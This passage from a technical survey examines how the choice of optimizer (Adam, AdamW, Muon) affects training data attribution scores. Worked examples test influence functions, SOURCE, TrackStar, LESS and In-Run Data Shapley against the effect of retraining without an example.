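### The first step, where size hardly matters

At the first step the corrected averages are $\hat m_1 = g_1$ and $\hat v_1 = g_1^2$, so the update is

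$$\theta_2 - \theta_1 = -\eta_1\,\frac{g_1}{|g_1|+\varepsilon} \approx -\eta_1\,\mathrm{sign}(g_1)$$

The earlier batch has gradients 1 and 3 and a learning rate of 0.1. Removing the first example lowers the average gradient from 2 to 1.5 but doesn't change its sign, so the Adam step has length 0.1 either way. The plain formula predicts that the removal changes the parameter by 0.05, but the actual change at this step is less than a billionth.

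Dividing the gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ does not fix this. The first example supplies a quarter of the numerator, so with the denominator fixed at 2, the scaled score predicts that the step shrinks by a quarter. Only the second-moment path corrects the error. At *s* = 1, the two terms in the formula for δ cancel exactly.

If removing an example flips the sign of the batch gradient, the error goes the other way. Let the gradients be 1 and −0.6, with an average of 0.2. Without the first example, the batch gradient is −0.3, so the step reverses from −0.1 to +0.1, a change of 0.2. The plain formula still predicts 0.05, and the derivative with both paths predicts zero, because the slope is measured only on one side of the sign change.

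Removing an example can also change later steps through Adam's stored averages, even if it doesn't flip the sign of the batch gradient. In the batch with gradients 1 and 3, the first batch gradient is 2, or 1.5 without the first example. If the second batch gradient is −2, the second step moves the parameter by 0.05 learning rates with the example and by 0.19 without it.

Late in training, a tiny gradient can have a large effect. Kingma and Ba discuss a coordinate whose gradient was zero at every earlier step, such as a parameter used only for a word that appeared in no earlier batch. The first example to give it a nonzero gradient moves it by (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) learning rates, about 3.2 at the default settings. If the gradient then returns to zero, the leftover momentum brings the total to about 32 learning rates. Ignoring ε, a gradient of 0.0001 moves the parameter as far as a gradient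 of 1, although its plain dot-product score is 10,000 times lower.

### Epsilon and weight decay

Adam's ε limits how much the scaling can amplify an example's contribution. Where a coordinate's root second moment is far above ε, ε has no noticeable effect. Where it is far below, the step is close to $\eta\,\hat m/\varepsilon$, which is ordinary momentum with a learning rate of η/ε, and the example has almost no effect through the second moment. The same run can contain coordinates of both kinds.

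The choice of ε can therefore change a ranking. In the example with root second moments of 1 and 0.01, if ε is 0.1, the score is 1/1.1 = 0.91 for *a* and 0.05/0.11 = 0.45 for *b*, so *a* ranks higher again. Computing a score for an Adam run requires the ε used in that run, which may differ from a library's default.

AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed keeping this shrinkage outside Adam's scaling. With its terms regrouped, the update that Deng and colleagues give is

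$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\left(\lambda\theta_t+\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}\right)$$

where λ is the strength of the decay. (In the original version the decay follows the learning-rate schedule but not the base learning rate.) The decay term contains no example's gradient, so removing an example leaves the rate of decay unchanged. Its effect on attribution is to multiply the gap between the two runs by 1 − ηλ at every step. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, 10,000 steps of decay alone would leave 37% of an early push. The factor is the same for every coordinate, so decay favours recent examples but does not reorder two pushes from the same step.

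L2 regularisation, the older alternative to AdamW's weight decay, adds λθ to the gradient. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that the two are equivalent for SGD once λ is rescaled by the learning rate, but not for Adam. Adam includes the extra term in both moments and divides it by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ with the rest of the gradient. If $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is 1 in one coordinate and 0.01 in another, the pull towards zero is 100 times stronger in the second for the same parameter value. Removing an example with a very large gradient would then also strengthen the regularisation in the coordinates it affected. An attribution score can account for weight decay under SGD by adding λ to the Hessian's diagonal, but this is wrong under AdamW because it applies Adam's scaling to the decay.

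### Muon works on whole matrices

Many recent language models use Adam for only some of their parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a family of DeepSeek language models, reports training most modules with the Muon optimizer and keeping AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and a few smaller groups. ArchSpace divides the parameters similarly.

Muon treats each weight matrix *W* as a unit. PyTorch's *Muon* documentation gives the steps, which without an optional variation called Nesterov momentum are

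$$B_t=\mu B_{t-1}+G_t, \qquad O_t\approx UV^\top \ \text{ where }\ B_t=U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad W_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t\lambda)W_t-\eta_t\,c\,O_t$$

$G_t$ is the batch gradient arranged as a matrix, μ is the momentum factor (0.95 by default) and *c* is a constant that depends on the matrix's shape. In the singular value decomposition of $B_t$, *U* and *V* hold directions, and Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly $B_t$ stretches along each direction. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) explains that Muon discards Σ and keeps the directions. In practice, Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with five rounds of matrix multiplication.

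A two-by-two example shows why no coordinate-wise correction can describe this. Let the momentum matrix be

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad O=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If an example supplied 1 of the 3 in the upper left, removing that example leaves *O* unchanged. If another example adds 0.31 in the upper right and nothing elsewhere, the upper-right entry of *O* rises by about 0.1 and the lower-left entry falls by about 0.1, even though the example's gradient there is zero. Adam-style scaling would keep the example's lower-left contribution at zero, because it multiplies each entry of the gradient by a number.

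Fan and colleagues call changes of the first kind radial, because these changes alter the stretching without turning the update. They prove that two examples that differ only radially get the same first-order score under an idealised Muon. A correction for Muon must also account for how the engineers divided the matrices. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), for example, reports splitting the query and key weights by attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) and applying Muon to each part separately. Splitting a matrix changes the update that a given gradient produces.

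### Optimizer-dependent influence and optimizer mismatch

An example can have different true effects under different optimizers (optimizer-dependent influence). This is easy to confuse with optimizer mismatch, which is Deng and colleagues' term for the error that results when a score assumes a different optimizer from the one that trained the model.

Over one small step, ignoring the second-moment path, example *a* matters more under SGD and example *b* matters more under Adam. Both rankings are correct, and the difference between them is optimizer-dependent influence. Mismatch occurs when someone trains with Adam, scores the examples with plain dot products and concludes that *a* mattered more. Applying Adam-scaled scores to an SGD run is also a mismatch.

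Optimizer-dependent influence and mismatch need different experiments. To test for the first, researchers retrain under both optimizers and compare the measured effects. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* provides this kind of evidence, reporting a near-zero correlation between SGD and Adam values. To test for mismatch, researchers compare each score from a single training run with the effect of removing the example from that run. The paper treats its retraining result as confirmation that SGD-based scores are inadequate for Adam, but this doesn't follow directly. An SGD-based score for an Adam run uses gradients from the parameters that Adam visited, so it isn't an estimate of what SGD would have done. How well it predicts Adam's behaviour has to be measured separately.

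A better attribution formula can remove the mismatch with the optimizer used in training, but an example's influence will still depend on that optimizer. If a team scores its data on a small model trained with AdamW and then trains a large model with Muon, the scores may be accurate for the first run but not for the second.

Matching the score to the optimizer doesn't always improve data selection either. Fan and colleagues trained small language models, using a score to choose half of each candidate batch. For models trained with AdamW, the AdamW-based score worked best. For models trained with a Muon variant, both the AdamW-based score and the plain gradient score beat the Muon-based one. However, their Muon-based score was a low-compute approximation that keeps the radial changes the ideal update discards, and they ran each setting with only one random seed. The experiment measured how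 well the models trained, so it doesn't show which score would best predict the effect of removing an example.

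## Can curvature stand in for the training path?

Following an example's effect through a training run with Adam requires tracking the parameters and two running averages at every step. Many methods instead use the curvature of the loss at one or a few checkpoints. This loses no accuracy in directions where training has converged, because the example's effect there no longer depends on the optimizer. But in flat and nearly flat directions, it still does.

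### When the optimizer drops out

Suppose the loss has a single minimum, and training reaches it both with and without the example. SGD and Adam then end at the same two points, so the removal has the same effect under both. In the earlier one-parameter case, SGD's pushes added up to 0.5/*n*. Now let a fixed preconditioner double every step. Each push grows from 0.1/*n* to 0.2/*n*, but the factor that shrinks it at every later step falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and 0.2/*n* × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) is again 0.5/*n*. For a preconditioning matrix *P* and an example gradient *g*, the sum is

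$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(I-\eta PH)^k\,\eta P g = \frac{1}{n}(\eta PH)^{-1}\eta P g = \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g$$

The preconditioner cancels and leaves the classical influence function.

Bae and colleagues tested this case with linear and logistic regression in the 2024 paper that introduced the SOURCE method. They computed the exact optimum for every subset of the data, without using gradient descent. Influence functions had a high LDS, even when the test removed a single example. When the same kinds of models had trained for only three epochs of SGD, influence functions did worse than SOURCE, and the gap narrowed with further training. Both models have convex losses, so unfinished training explains the gap without appeal to neural network complexity.

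### Many solutions and an early stop

A large network usually has many sets of parameters that fit its training data equally well, which researchers call underspecification. Bae, Ng and colleagues point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that the solution that training reaches then depends on the details of optimization. On a quadratic loss, for example, gradient descent ends at the minimum nearest its starting point.

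Adam and SGD can end at different parameters that fit the training data equally well. For example, suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and has one training example, with inputs (1, 2) and target 5. Every pair of parameters with $w_1+2w_2=5$ fits it exactly. Starting from zero, SGD moves along (1, 2) and ends at the parameters (1, 2). The two gradients always have the ratio 1 to 2, but Adam's division by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ removes that ratio, so both parameters move equally and end at about 1.67. Without the example, both runs stay at zero. Removing it therefore lowers the prediction on the test input (1, 0) by 1 under SGD and by about 1.67 under Adam.

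The influence function gives neither number. The loss is flat along (2, −1), so the Hessian has no inverse. The example's gradient is also zero at a perfect fit, so any substitute for the inverse gives a score of zero. Zero is the correct slope, because a run with the example at half weight would still fit it perfectly. The error comes from extrapolating that slope to removing the example completely.

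Stopping training early causes a separate problem, even when there is only one minimum. In a direction with curvature 0.001, the inverse Hessian multiplies an example's gradient by 1,000. But 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 can multiply it by at most 10, so the formula overstates the effect a hundredfold. A preconditioner that enlarges the steps in this direction would raise that limit, so the size of the effect would depend on the optimizer.

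### What the damped inverse Hessian computes

Engineers who apply influence functions to networks usually make two changes to the formula. They add a constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. They also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^\top H_{y_i} J_i$$

$J_i$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on example *i* with respect to the parameters, and $H_{y_i}$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. *G* leaves out the curvature of the network itself. If the loss is convex in the outputs, *G* has no negative eigenvalues, so *G* + λ*I* is invertible for any λ above zero.

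These changes began as numerical repairs, but Bae, Ng and colleagues showed that they also change the question. The damped formula is the first-order solution of a different problem, which for the removal of example *z* reads

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(\hat y_i(\theta),\hat y_i(\theta^s)\big)-\frac{1}{n}\ell(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

where $\theta^s$ are the final parameters, converged or not, and $\hat y_i$ is the network's output on example *i*. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far the new output is from the old one. For squared error, it is half the squared difference. The problem asks for parameters that fit *z* worse while keeping the other predictions and the parameters themselves close to where they were. Its solution is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

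Bae, Ng and colleagues divided the difference between an influence estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- The formula describes continued training from the final parameters, whereas retraining starts afresh.
- Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
- The final parameters are not at a minimum.
- The formula is a linear approximation.
- The solver computes the inverse only approximately.

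Across tasks from regression to language modelling, the first three parts caused most of the mismatch. The last two, which make up the whole difference between the influence estimate and the PBRF, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining. They also argued that the PBRF can be the better quantity to estimate for an unconverged model, since much of what changes in retraining only reflects longer training. This is a good objection to a test that continues training from the final parameters, but it applies less to a fresh run with the same number of steps, which doesn't train for longer.

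The PBRF's objective includes neither the optimizer nor the training schedule, so an SGD run and an Adam run that ended at the same parameters would get the same scores, even though retraining could affect them differently. A score that agrees with the PBRF therefore isn't necessarily faithful. This matters for current results because *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses the PBRF as its reference to evaluate estimates for groups of examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the same interpretation for language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) does so for steering a model through its internal activations.

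### SOURCE

SOURCE recovers part of the training path without storing every step. Bae and colleagues derive it from the unrolled formula for SGD:

1. Average the unrolled effect over random batch orders, so that only the expected contribution of an example matters and not the step at which it appeared.
2. Cut the run into a few segments. Segment ℓ has $K_\ell$ steps.
3. Within a segment, treat the Hessians and the example's gradients as stationary, with means $\bar H_\ell$ and $\bar g_\ell$, and as independent from step to step. Replace the learning rate with its average, $\bar\eta_\ell$.
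4. Add up the pushes within each segment, which now form a geometric series.
5. Carry each segment's total through the later segments to the end of training.

Step 4 gives the shift that has accumulated by the end of segment ℓ:

$$r_\ell=\frac{1}{n}\left(I-e^{-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell\bar H_\ell}\right)\bar H_\ell^{-1}\,\bar g_\ell$$

Step 5 multiplies $r_\ell$ by a factor $e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}$ for each later segment and sums the results. In a direction with curvature σ, this factor is the scalar $e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma}$, so early effects fade fastest along sharply curved directions, as they do in exact unrolling.

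The formula for $r_\ell$ multiplies the example's gradient by $(1-e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma})/\sigma$ in each direction. Bae and colleagues note that this behaves much like the damped inverse 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(η̄*K*). With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, λ is 0.1:

| Curvature σ | Undamped inverse | SOURCE factor | Damped inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5 |
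| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 9.9 |

The SOURCE factor exceeds the damped one by at most about 30% at any curvature. Damping therefore approximates the effect of stopping early, and the right amount of damping depends on how long the run was. An ordinary influence function is roughly SOURCE with a single segment.

Bae and colleagues applied this to networks using six checkpoints split across three segments of training. They approximated the curvature with EK-FAC, which builds each layer's Gauss-Newton matrix separately from two much smaller matrices. With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times the computation of an EK-FAC influence function. It also needs the original run's learning rates and step counts, which outsiders often don't have.

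**Momentum and Adam.** The main derivation is for SGD, and an appendix extends it to optimizers that multiply the gradient by a matrix $P_k$. It holds this matrix fixed within each segment, at $\bar P_\ell$. The damped form of the shift then becomes

$$r_\ell\approx\frac{1}{n}\left(\bar H_\ell+\lambda\bar P_\ell^{-1}\right)^{-1}\bar g_\ell$$

The optimizer appears only in the damping. If two coordinates both have curvature 0.1 but have root second moments of 1 and 0.01, Adam multiplies their gradients by 1 and 100. With λ = 0.1, the damping is 0.1 in the first coordinate and 0.001 in the second, so the factors 1/(curvature + damping) are 5 and about 9.9. The second factor is near the undamped value of 10 because Adam's larger steps have brought that coordinate close to convergence. As the run gets longer, λ and the difference between the optimizers both go to zero.

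This extension treats Adam's denominator as fixed when the example's weight changes, so it leaves out the example's influence through the second-moment estimate. For SGD with momentum, Bae and colleagues multiply the learning rate by 1/(1 − β), because their version of momentum omits the factor 1 − β. This gives the correct total contribution from each gradient but ignores how momentum spreads that contribution over later steps. The delay matters little in a long segment and more for the last few batches. For AdamW, EK-FAC does not combine easily with the preconditioner, so they compute the matrix exponential from a diagonal approximation of the Hessian and keep EK-FAC for the inverse. The derivation has no weight-decay term.

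SOURCE was the most accurate of the methods that Bae and colleagues compared in 2024. On a small clothing-image classifier trained by SGD with momentum, with half the data removed in each test, its LDS was 0.46 from a single run. Influence functions scored 0.30 and TracIn 0.20. Hydra, which follows the training path but sets the Hessian to zero, scored 0.16, so following the path without curvature did not help here. Averaging scores over ten runs raised SOURCE to 0.53 and influence functions to 0.45.

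SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the classical assumptions fail. When Bae and colleagues gave 30% of the examples wrong labels and trained for only three epochs, influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did better than both. They also trained a model on one dataset and then on another, and tested the effect of removing data from the first stage. SOURCE did well here too, whereas influence functions cannot separate the stages.

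SOURCE also had the highest single-run LDS on the AdamW tasks, which involved fine-tuning the language models BERT and GPT-2. But Bae and colleagues did not compare versions with and without the preconditioner, so we can't tell from their results how much the Adam extension contributes. Quirke and colleagues later found that exact differentiation did much better than SOURCE on GPT-2.

Of SOURCE's assumptions, stationarity is the most likely to fail at scale. Bae and colleagues warn that gradients and curvature may change drastically while a large transformer trains. SOURCE would then need more segments and more computation.

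### Influence functions as a limit of unrolling

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) justify influence functions without assuming convexity. They treat a training run as one draw from a distribution over models, since the starting point and the batches are random. Attribution then means predicting how this distribution changes when an example is removed. LDS measures the change in its mean, but removing an example can also change its spread. In a small regression task, removing one example shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs.

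To relate this to influence functions, Mlodozeniec and colleagues follow the parameters and the estimated effect of removal, *r*, together. At each SGD step,

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\mathbf 1[z\in B_t]\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)$$

where the indicator **1** equals 1 if the batch contains *z* and 0 otherwise. On average the example contributes a push of $\eta_t\nabla\ell/n$, while curvature removes $\eta_tHr$. The two balance when $Hr=\nabla\ell/n$. If *H* has an inverse, this is the classical formula. Otherwise *r* is the influence function computed with a pseudoinverse, which inverts only the curved directions, plus an undetermined part along the flat ones.

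Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that *r* converges to this set of solutions under the following conditions:

- The gradients and Hessians are bounded and change smoothly, and the parameters and *r* stay bounded during training.
- The batches are independent random draws. The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum, as with a rate proportional to 1/*t*.
- The parameters approach a local minimum and not a saddle point, and an idealised continuous version of gradient descent converges fast enough nearby.
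- At the minimum, the example's gradient has no component along flat directions, and the nonzero curvatures stay clear of zero.

These conditions allow many minima, but the theorem covers only plain SGD. A constant preconditioner would probably not change the result, because rescaling the parameters turns preconditioned SGD into plain SGD and leaves the balance condition the same. Adam's preconditioner isn't constant, so this argument doesn't apply to Adam.

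The part along flat directions depends on the history of the run. For linear and logistic regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that this part stays at zero throughout SGD training. This holds because every SGD update for such a model is a combination of the training inputs. Adam's scaling breaks that property. In the two-parameter example above, Adam's solution differs from SGD's by (0.67, −0.33), which lies exactly along the flat direction.

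On a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, influence functions and unrolled differentiation eventually agreed, with a correlation of about 0.9. The gradient of the measurement had almost no component along flat directions, so the undetermined part hardly affected the predictions. This is reassuring about perfectly flat directions, but only in one small model trained with SGD. The test also compares two estimates only with each other, and a real run may end long before they agree.

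Another theorem in the same paper assumes that the final parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which parameters with a lower loss are exponentially more likely. As the distribution concentrates on the lowest-loss solutions, the influence function becomes the best small shift for turning samples from the original distribution into samples from the retrained one. Because the assumed distribution depends only on the loss and not on the optimizer, the theorem can't show that the influence function works for Adam, which may reach some solutions more often than others with the same loss.

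### Can a better solver help?

Even with the right formula, computing $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ times a vector is hard for a large network. Koh and Liang used an iterative method that repeats

$$v\leftarrow v-\alpha\left[(G+\lambda I)v-\nabla f\right]$$

until *v* stops changing, where α is a step size. Sharply curved directions converge quickly, but flat ones can take thousands of iterations. Stopping after *J* iterations has nearly the same effect as adding 1/(α*J*) to the damping, so an impatient user gets a more heavily damped score than intended. EK-FAC is faster, but its simplifications introduce an error that more computation cannot reduce.

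*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen et al., 2025) combines EK-FAC with iterative correction in a method called ASTRA. ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC answer and multiplies each correction by the EK-FAC inverse, which makes convergence speed more even across directions. In the paper's experiments, it usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations. The LDS of influence functions rose to around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several runs often raised it to 0.6. The largest gain was on a convolutional image classifier, where the averaged score rose from 0.25 to 0.6.

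This gain and Bae, Ng and colleagues' finding that solver error is small seem to conflict because the two papers measured different things. Bae, Ng and colleagues compared the sizes of the errors, whereas LDS depends on how well the scores rank subsets. EK-FAC also makes extra approximations for convolutional layers. Some failures that critics attributed to influence function theory evidently came from poor approximations of the inverse.

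Wang, Nguyen and colleagues also computed the score on two small image classifiers using only the part of the solution that lay in high-curvature directions, and the LDS dropped. The nearly flat directions therefore contain much of the useful information. These are also the directions where, in SOURCE's formula, the effect depends most on the length of the run and the optimizer's scaling. Nearly flat directions are therefore not harmless, even though the concrete-strength experiment suggests that perfectly flat ones may be.

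An exact solver can't correct this dependence if the equation leaves out the optimizer. In the two-coordinate Adam example, uniform damping gives both coordinates a factor of 5, even with a perfect solver. The corrected factors are 5 and 9.9, which require a change to the damping. ASTRA can also improve SOURCE, since each segment involves a damped inverse, but it inherits SOURCE's assumptions about the segments. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the solver limits accuracy in some settings and the method's assumptions limit it in others. They expect averaging over runs to help when the assumptions are the problem, for example when there is no unique optimum. But if every run uses Adam and every score omits it, averaging doesn't remove that error.

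### TrackStar and Adam's second moments

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, took something from the optimizer itself. Their method, TrackStar, searched 160 billion tokens of training text for examples that influenced a model with 8 billion parameters. It turns each example into a vector

$$\phi(z)=R^{-1/2}\,\Pi\,\frac{\nabla\ell(z,\theta)}{\sqrt V}$$

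and scores a training example by the cosine between its vector and that of the test question. *V* is the second moment from Adafactor, a relative of Adam that uses less memory. Π is a random projection that compresses the gradient, and *R* is a curvature estimate built from the compressed gradients.

Chang and colleagues interpret the division by $\sqrt V$ both as a way to bring the gradients closer to what the optimizer used and as a diagonal version of the Gauss-Newton correction. The formula fits the second interpretation, based on curvature, better. TrackStar divides both the training and test gradients by $\sqrt V$, so their dot product contains a division by *V*, while an Adam step divides only the training gradient. For the earlier examples *a* and *b*, with root second moments of 1 and 0.01, the Adam-scaled scores were 1 and 5. Dividing both gradients gives 1 and 500.

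The other parts of TrackStar change these numbers, and without compression they would remove *V* altogether. Let *C* be the curvature estimate built from the original gradients and *D* the diagonal matrix with entries $1/\sqrt V$. The estimate from the scaled gradients is then *DCD*, and if it has an inverse,

$$\nabla f^\top D\,(DCD)^{-1}D\,\nabla\ell=\nabla f^\top C^{-1}\nabla\ell$$

In TrackStar itself, *V* makes a difference because the method compresses the gradients and estimates *R* in separate blocks. Chang and colleagues value the correction because it stops a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating the compressed vectors. The correction doesn't describe how Adam accumulated an example's effect during training, and it leaves out the example's own influence on the denominator. The cosine also discards the size of the example's gradient, so the score can't predict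 how large the effect of removing the example would be.

Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model many times was infeasible, so Chang and colleagues trained the final model for a single step on one retrieved example, using the original optimizer settings, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Examples retrieved by TrackStar raised this probability more than those retrieved by the other methods they tried. The test measures the effect of one more exposure at the end of training, not the effect of removing an example the model saw much earlier. Even for this test, a first-order score would divide by $\sqrt V$ once and keep the size of the gradient.

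## Can a score be corrected one optimizer step at a time?

The simplest way to adapt the gradient-dot score to Adam is to replace the training example's gradient with the update Adam would make from it. This requires only the optimizer's state at the step where the example is used. These scores predict the effect of a single Adam step very well, but they omit the effect an example has after its own step, which is most of its effect under Adam.

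### Adam-adjusted gradients

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, wanted to choose fine-tuning data for a target task from a handful of validation examples. For a candidate *z* and a checkpoint with stored moments *m* and *v*, they compute

$$\Gamma(z)=\frac{\tilde m}{\sqrt{\tilde v+\varepsilon}}, \qquad \tilde m=\frac{\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)\nabla\ell(z)}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \tilde v=\frac{\beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)\nabla\ell(z)^2}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

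Γ(*z*) multiplied by the learning rate is the step Adam would take if *z* were the whole next batch. The dot product of Γ(*z*) with the validation gradient estimates how much that step would lower the validation loss.

Γ(*z*) is computed as if *z* were the whole batch, but Xia and colleagues trained with batches of 128, where one example supplies 1/128 of the gradient. Γ(*z*) also contains β₁*m*, which comes from earlier data and would be there without *z*. In a dot product, this history adds nearly the same amount to every candidate's score, so it hardly affects the ranking.

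The final LESS score, however, is a sum of cosines over checkpoints, weighted by the learning rates. The gradient of an answer is the average over its tokens, and Xia and colleagues found that this average shrinks as answers get longer, so short answers dominate a dot product. With dot products, the examples selected for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, averaged 11 tokens, compared with 105 for a random selection. Models trained on dot-product selections did worse than models trained on random data on two of three benchmarks, while models trained on cosine selections did better than random on all three.

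Xia and colleagues don't regard the length bias as a failure of the influence formula, because a step on a short answer does tend to move the model further. The cosine discards this size information, which helps selection but makes the score predict the effect of one step less accurately.

LESS applies Adam's scaling to training gradients but not to validation gradients. This follows from the derivation, in which the change in validation loss is the validation gradient multiplied by the parameter update, and Adam changes only the update. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) describes the same asymmetry, and Liu and colleagues' library lets users turn off the scaling for the validation pass.

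The cosine is harder to justify here, because it compares the directions of a scaled and an unscaled vector. Suppose the validation gradient is (1, 0.01), the root second moments are 1 and 0.01, and there is no momentum from earlier steps:

| Training example | Gradient | Adam-adjusted gradient | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact copy of the validation example | (1, 0.01) | (1, 1) | 1.01 | 0.71 |
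| another example | (1, 0.0001) | (1, 0.01) | 1.0001 | 1.00 |

The copy would lower the validation loss slightly more, but the cosine ranks it well below the other example.

### Whose optimizer state?

Γ(*z*) depends on the moments *m* and *v*, which depend on the data the model has already seen, but the score is meant to choose the data it will see. Xia and colleagues avoid this circularity with a warm-up run on a random 5% of the data for four epochs, saving a checkpoint after each. The moments therefore come from the warm-up run rather than the final one.

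Without a warm-up, Adam's moment estimates may be unavailable, because developers who publish a model's weights often don't release the optimizer state. Xia and colleagues therefore had to use the plain SGD formula when they scored data with the original Llama-2-7B. Training on the data selected this way led to an average benchmark score of 46.2, compared with 49.3 for data selected after a warm-up. The two setups differ in both checkpoint and formula, so the gap can't be attributed to Adam's scaling alone.

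A cleaner comparison kept the warm-up and changed only the formula. Random selection averaged 46.0, the plain gradient score 49.7 and the Adam version 50.5, so most of the gain came from using gradients at all. The plain score was slightly ahead on one of the three benchmarks. A third version, which replaced Γ(*z*) with the sign of each gradient entry, reached only 47.8. Selection results are weak evidence of faithfulness. Xia and colleagues also say that scores of this type can be used to answer what-if questions about only one optimization step at a time.

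### The Shapley value of one step

A second line of work starts from the question of how to share credit fairly. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. Let *U*(*S*) be the benefit of training on a subset *S*, such as the fall in validation loss. The Shapley value of *z* is its average marginal contribution over subsets of the other examples:

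$$\phi(z)=\frac{A_0(z)+A_1(z)+\dots+A_{N-1}(z)}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of examples and $A_j(z)$ is the average gain from adding *z* to a set of *j* other examples, taken over all such sets.

Suppose training on either of two identical examples lowers the loss by 6, and training on both also lowers it by 6. Removing one of the pair changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Each has a Shapley value of 3, the average of 6 (when it comes first) and 0 (when it comes second). Shapley values add up to the total benefit, which makes them attractive for paying data owners, but they don't measure the effect of removing one example.

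Computing Shapley values directly takes a retraining for every subset. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid this by defining a separate utility for each update. With the sign chosen so that helpful examples score positive, it is

$$U_t(S)=f(\theta_t)-f\big(\theta_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

where $\theta_{t+1}(S)$ is the result of taking step *t* with only those members of the batch that belong to *S*. An example's In-Run Data Shapley value is the sum of its Shapley values over all steps. Every step starts from the parameters that the actual run had reached, so leaving an example out of step 10 does not alter the start of step 11.

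For SGD, $U_t(S)$ is, to first order, a sum of gradient-dot scores, one per example. Adding *z* therefore adds the same amount whatever else is in the subset, and that amount is the Shapley value of *z*. This makes the first-order method the step-by-step version of TracIn. On GPT-2, the first-order approximation was generally within 10% of the actual loss change at one step. Wang, Mittal and colleagues also derive a second-order version, generally within 4%, in which similar examples in a batch share credit.

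The computation relies on a shortcut that they call the ghost dot-product. In a linear layer, an example's gradient is the outer product of its input *a* and the error signal δ that backpropagation sends to the layer's output. The dot product of two such gradients is

$$\langle\delta a^\top,\ \delta' a'^\top\rangle=(\delta\cdot\delta')\,(a\cdot a')$$

Let *a* = (1, 2), δ = (3, 1), *a*′ = (2, 0) and δ′ = (1, 1). The inputs have a dot product of 2 and the error signals have a dot product of 4, so the gradients have a dot product of 2 × 4 = 8. Forming both gradient matrices and summing the products of their matching entries also gives 8. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the shortcut uses 2,000 numbers per example instead of a gradient with a million entries. For text, the gradient dot product is the sum of such products over pairs of token positions. One backward pass over the batch and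 the validation example produces all the numbers needed, so attribution takes little longer than ordinary training.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues used the SGD score as a proxy for an Adam score and left a proper extension to Adam for later work. When they removed the texts with negative values from a sample of the Pile, a new GPT-2 reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer iterations.

### Freezing Adam's state

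Under Adam, the gain from adding *z* to a batch depends on the rest of the batch, because all the examples share a denominator. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* makes the gains additive again by treating the old moments $m_{t-1}$ and $v_{t-1}$ as constants at each step.

The paper's main theorem gives the score, apart from its sign, as

$$\eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

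If $m_t$ is the batch's running average, as in ordinary Adam, every example in the batch gets the same score. The term that tells examples apart appears only in the appendix. With a factor of 1/*b* for averaging over the batch, it is

$$\text{score}_t(z)=\frac{\eta_t}{b}\cdot\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_1^t}\ \nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\frac{\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t-1}}+\varepsilon}$$

This is the gradient-dot score with Adam's scaling applied to the training gradient and a momentum factor that settles at 0.1 when β₁ is 0.9.

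The appendix adds a history term, the dot product of the validation gradient with the scaled old momentum. This term is the same for every example in the batch. By definition, the Shapley value should not include it, since the old momentum moves the model whether or not *z* is present. Keeping it would give a nonzero score to an example with a zero gradient, which would violate the Shapley axioms. The ranking within one batch would not change, but an example in a batch where momentum helped would gain credit relative to an example in another batch.

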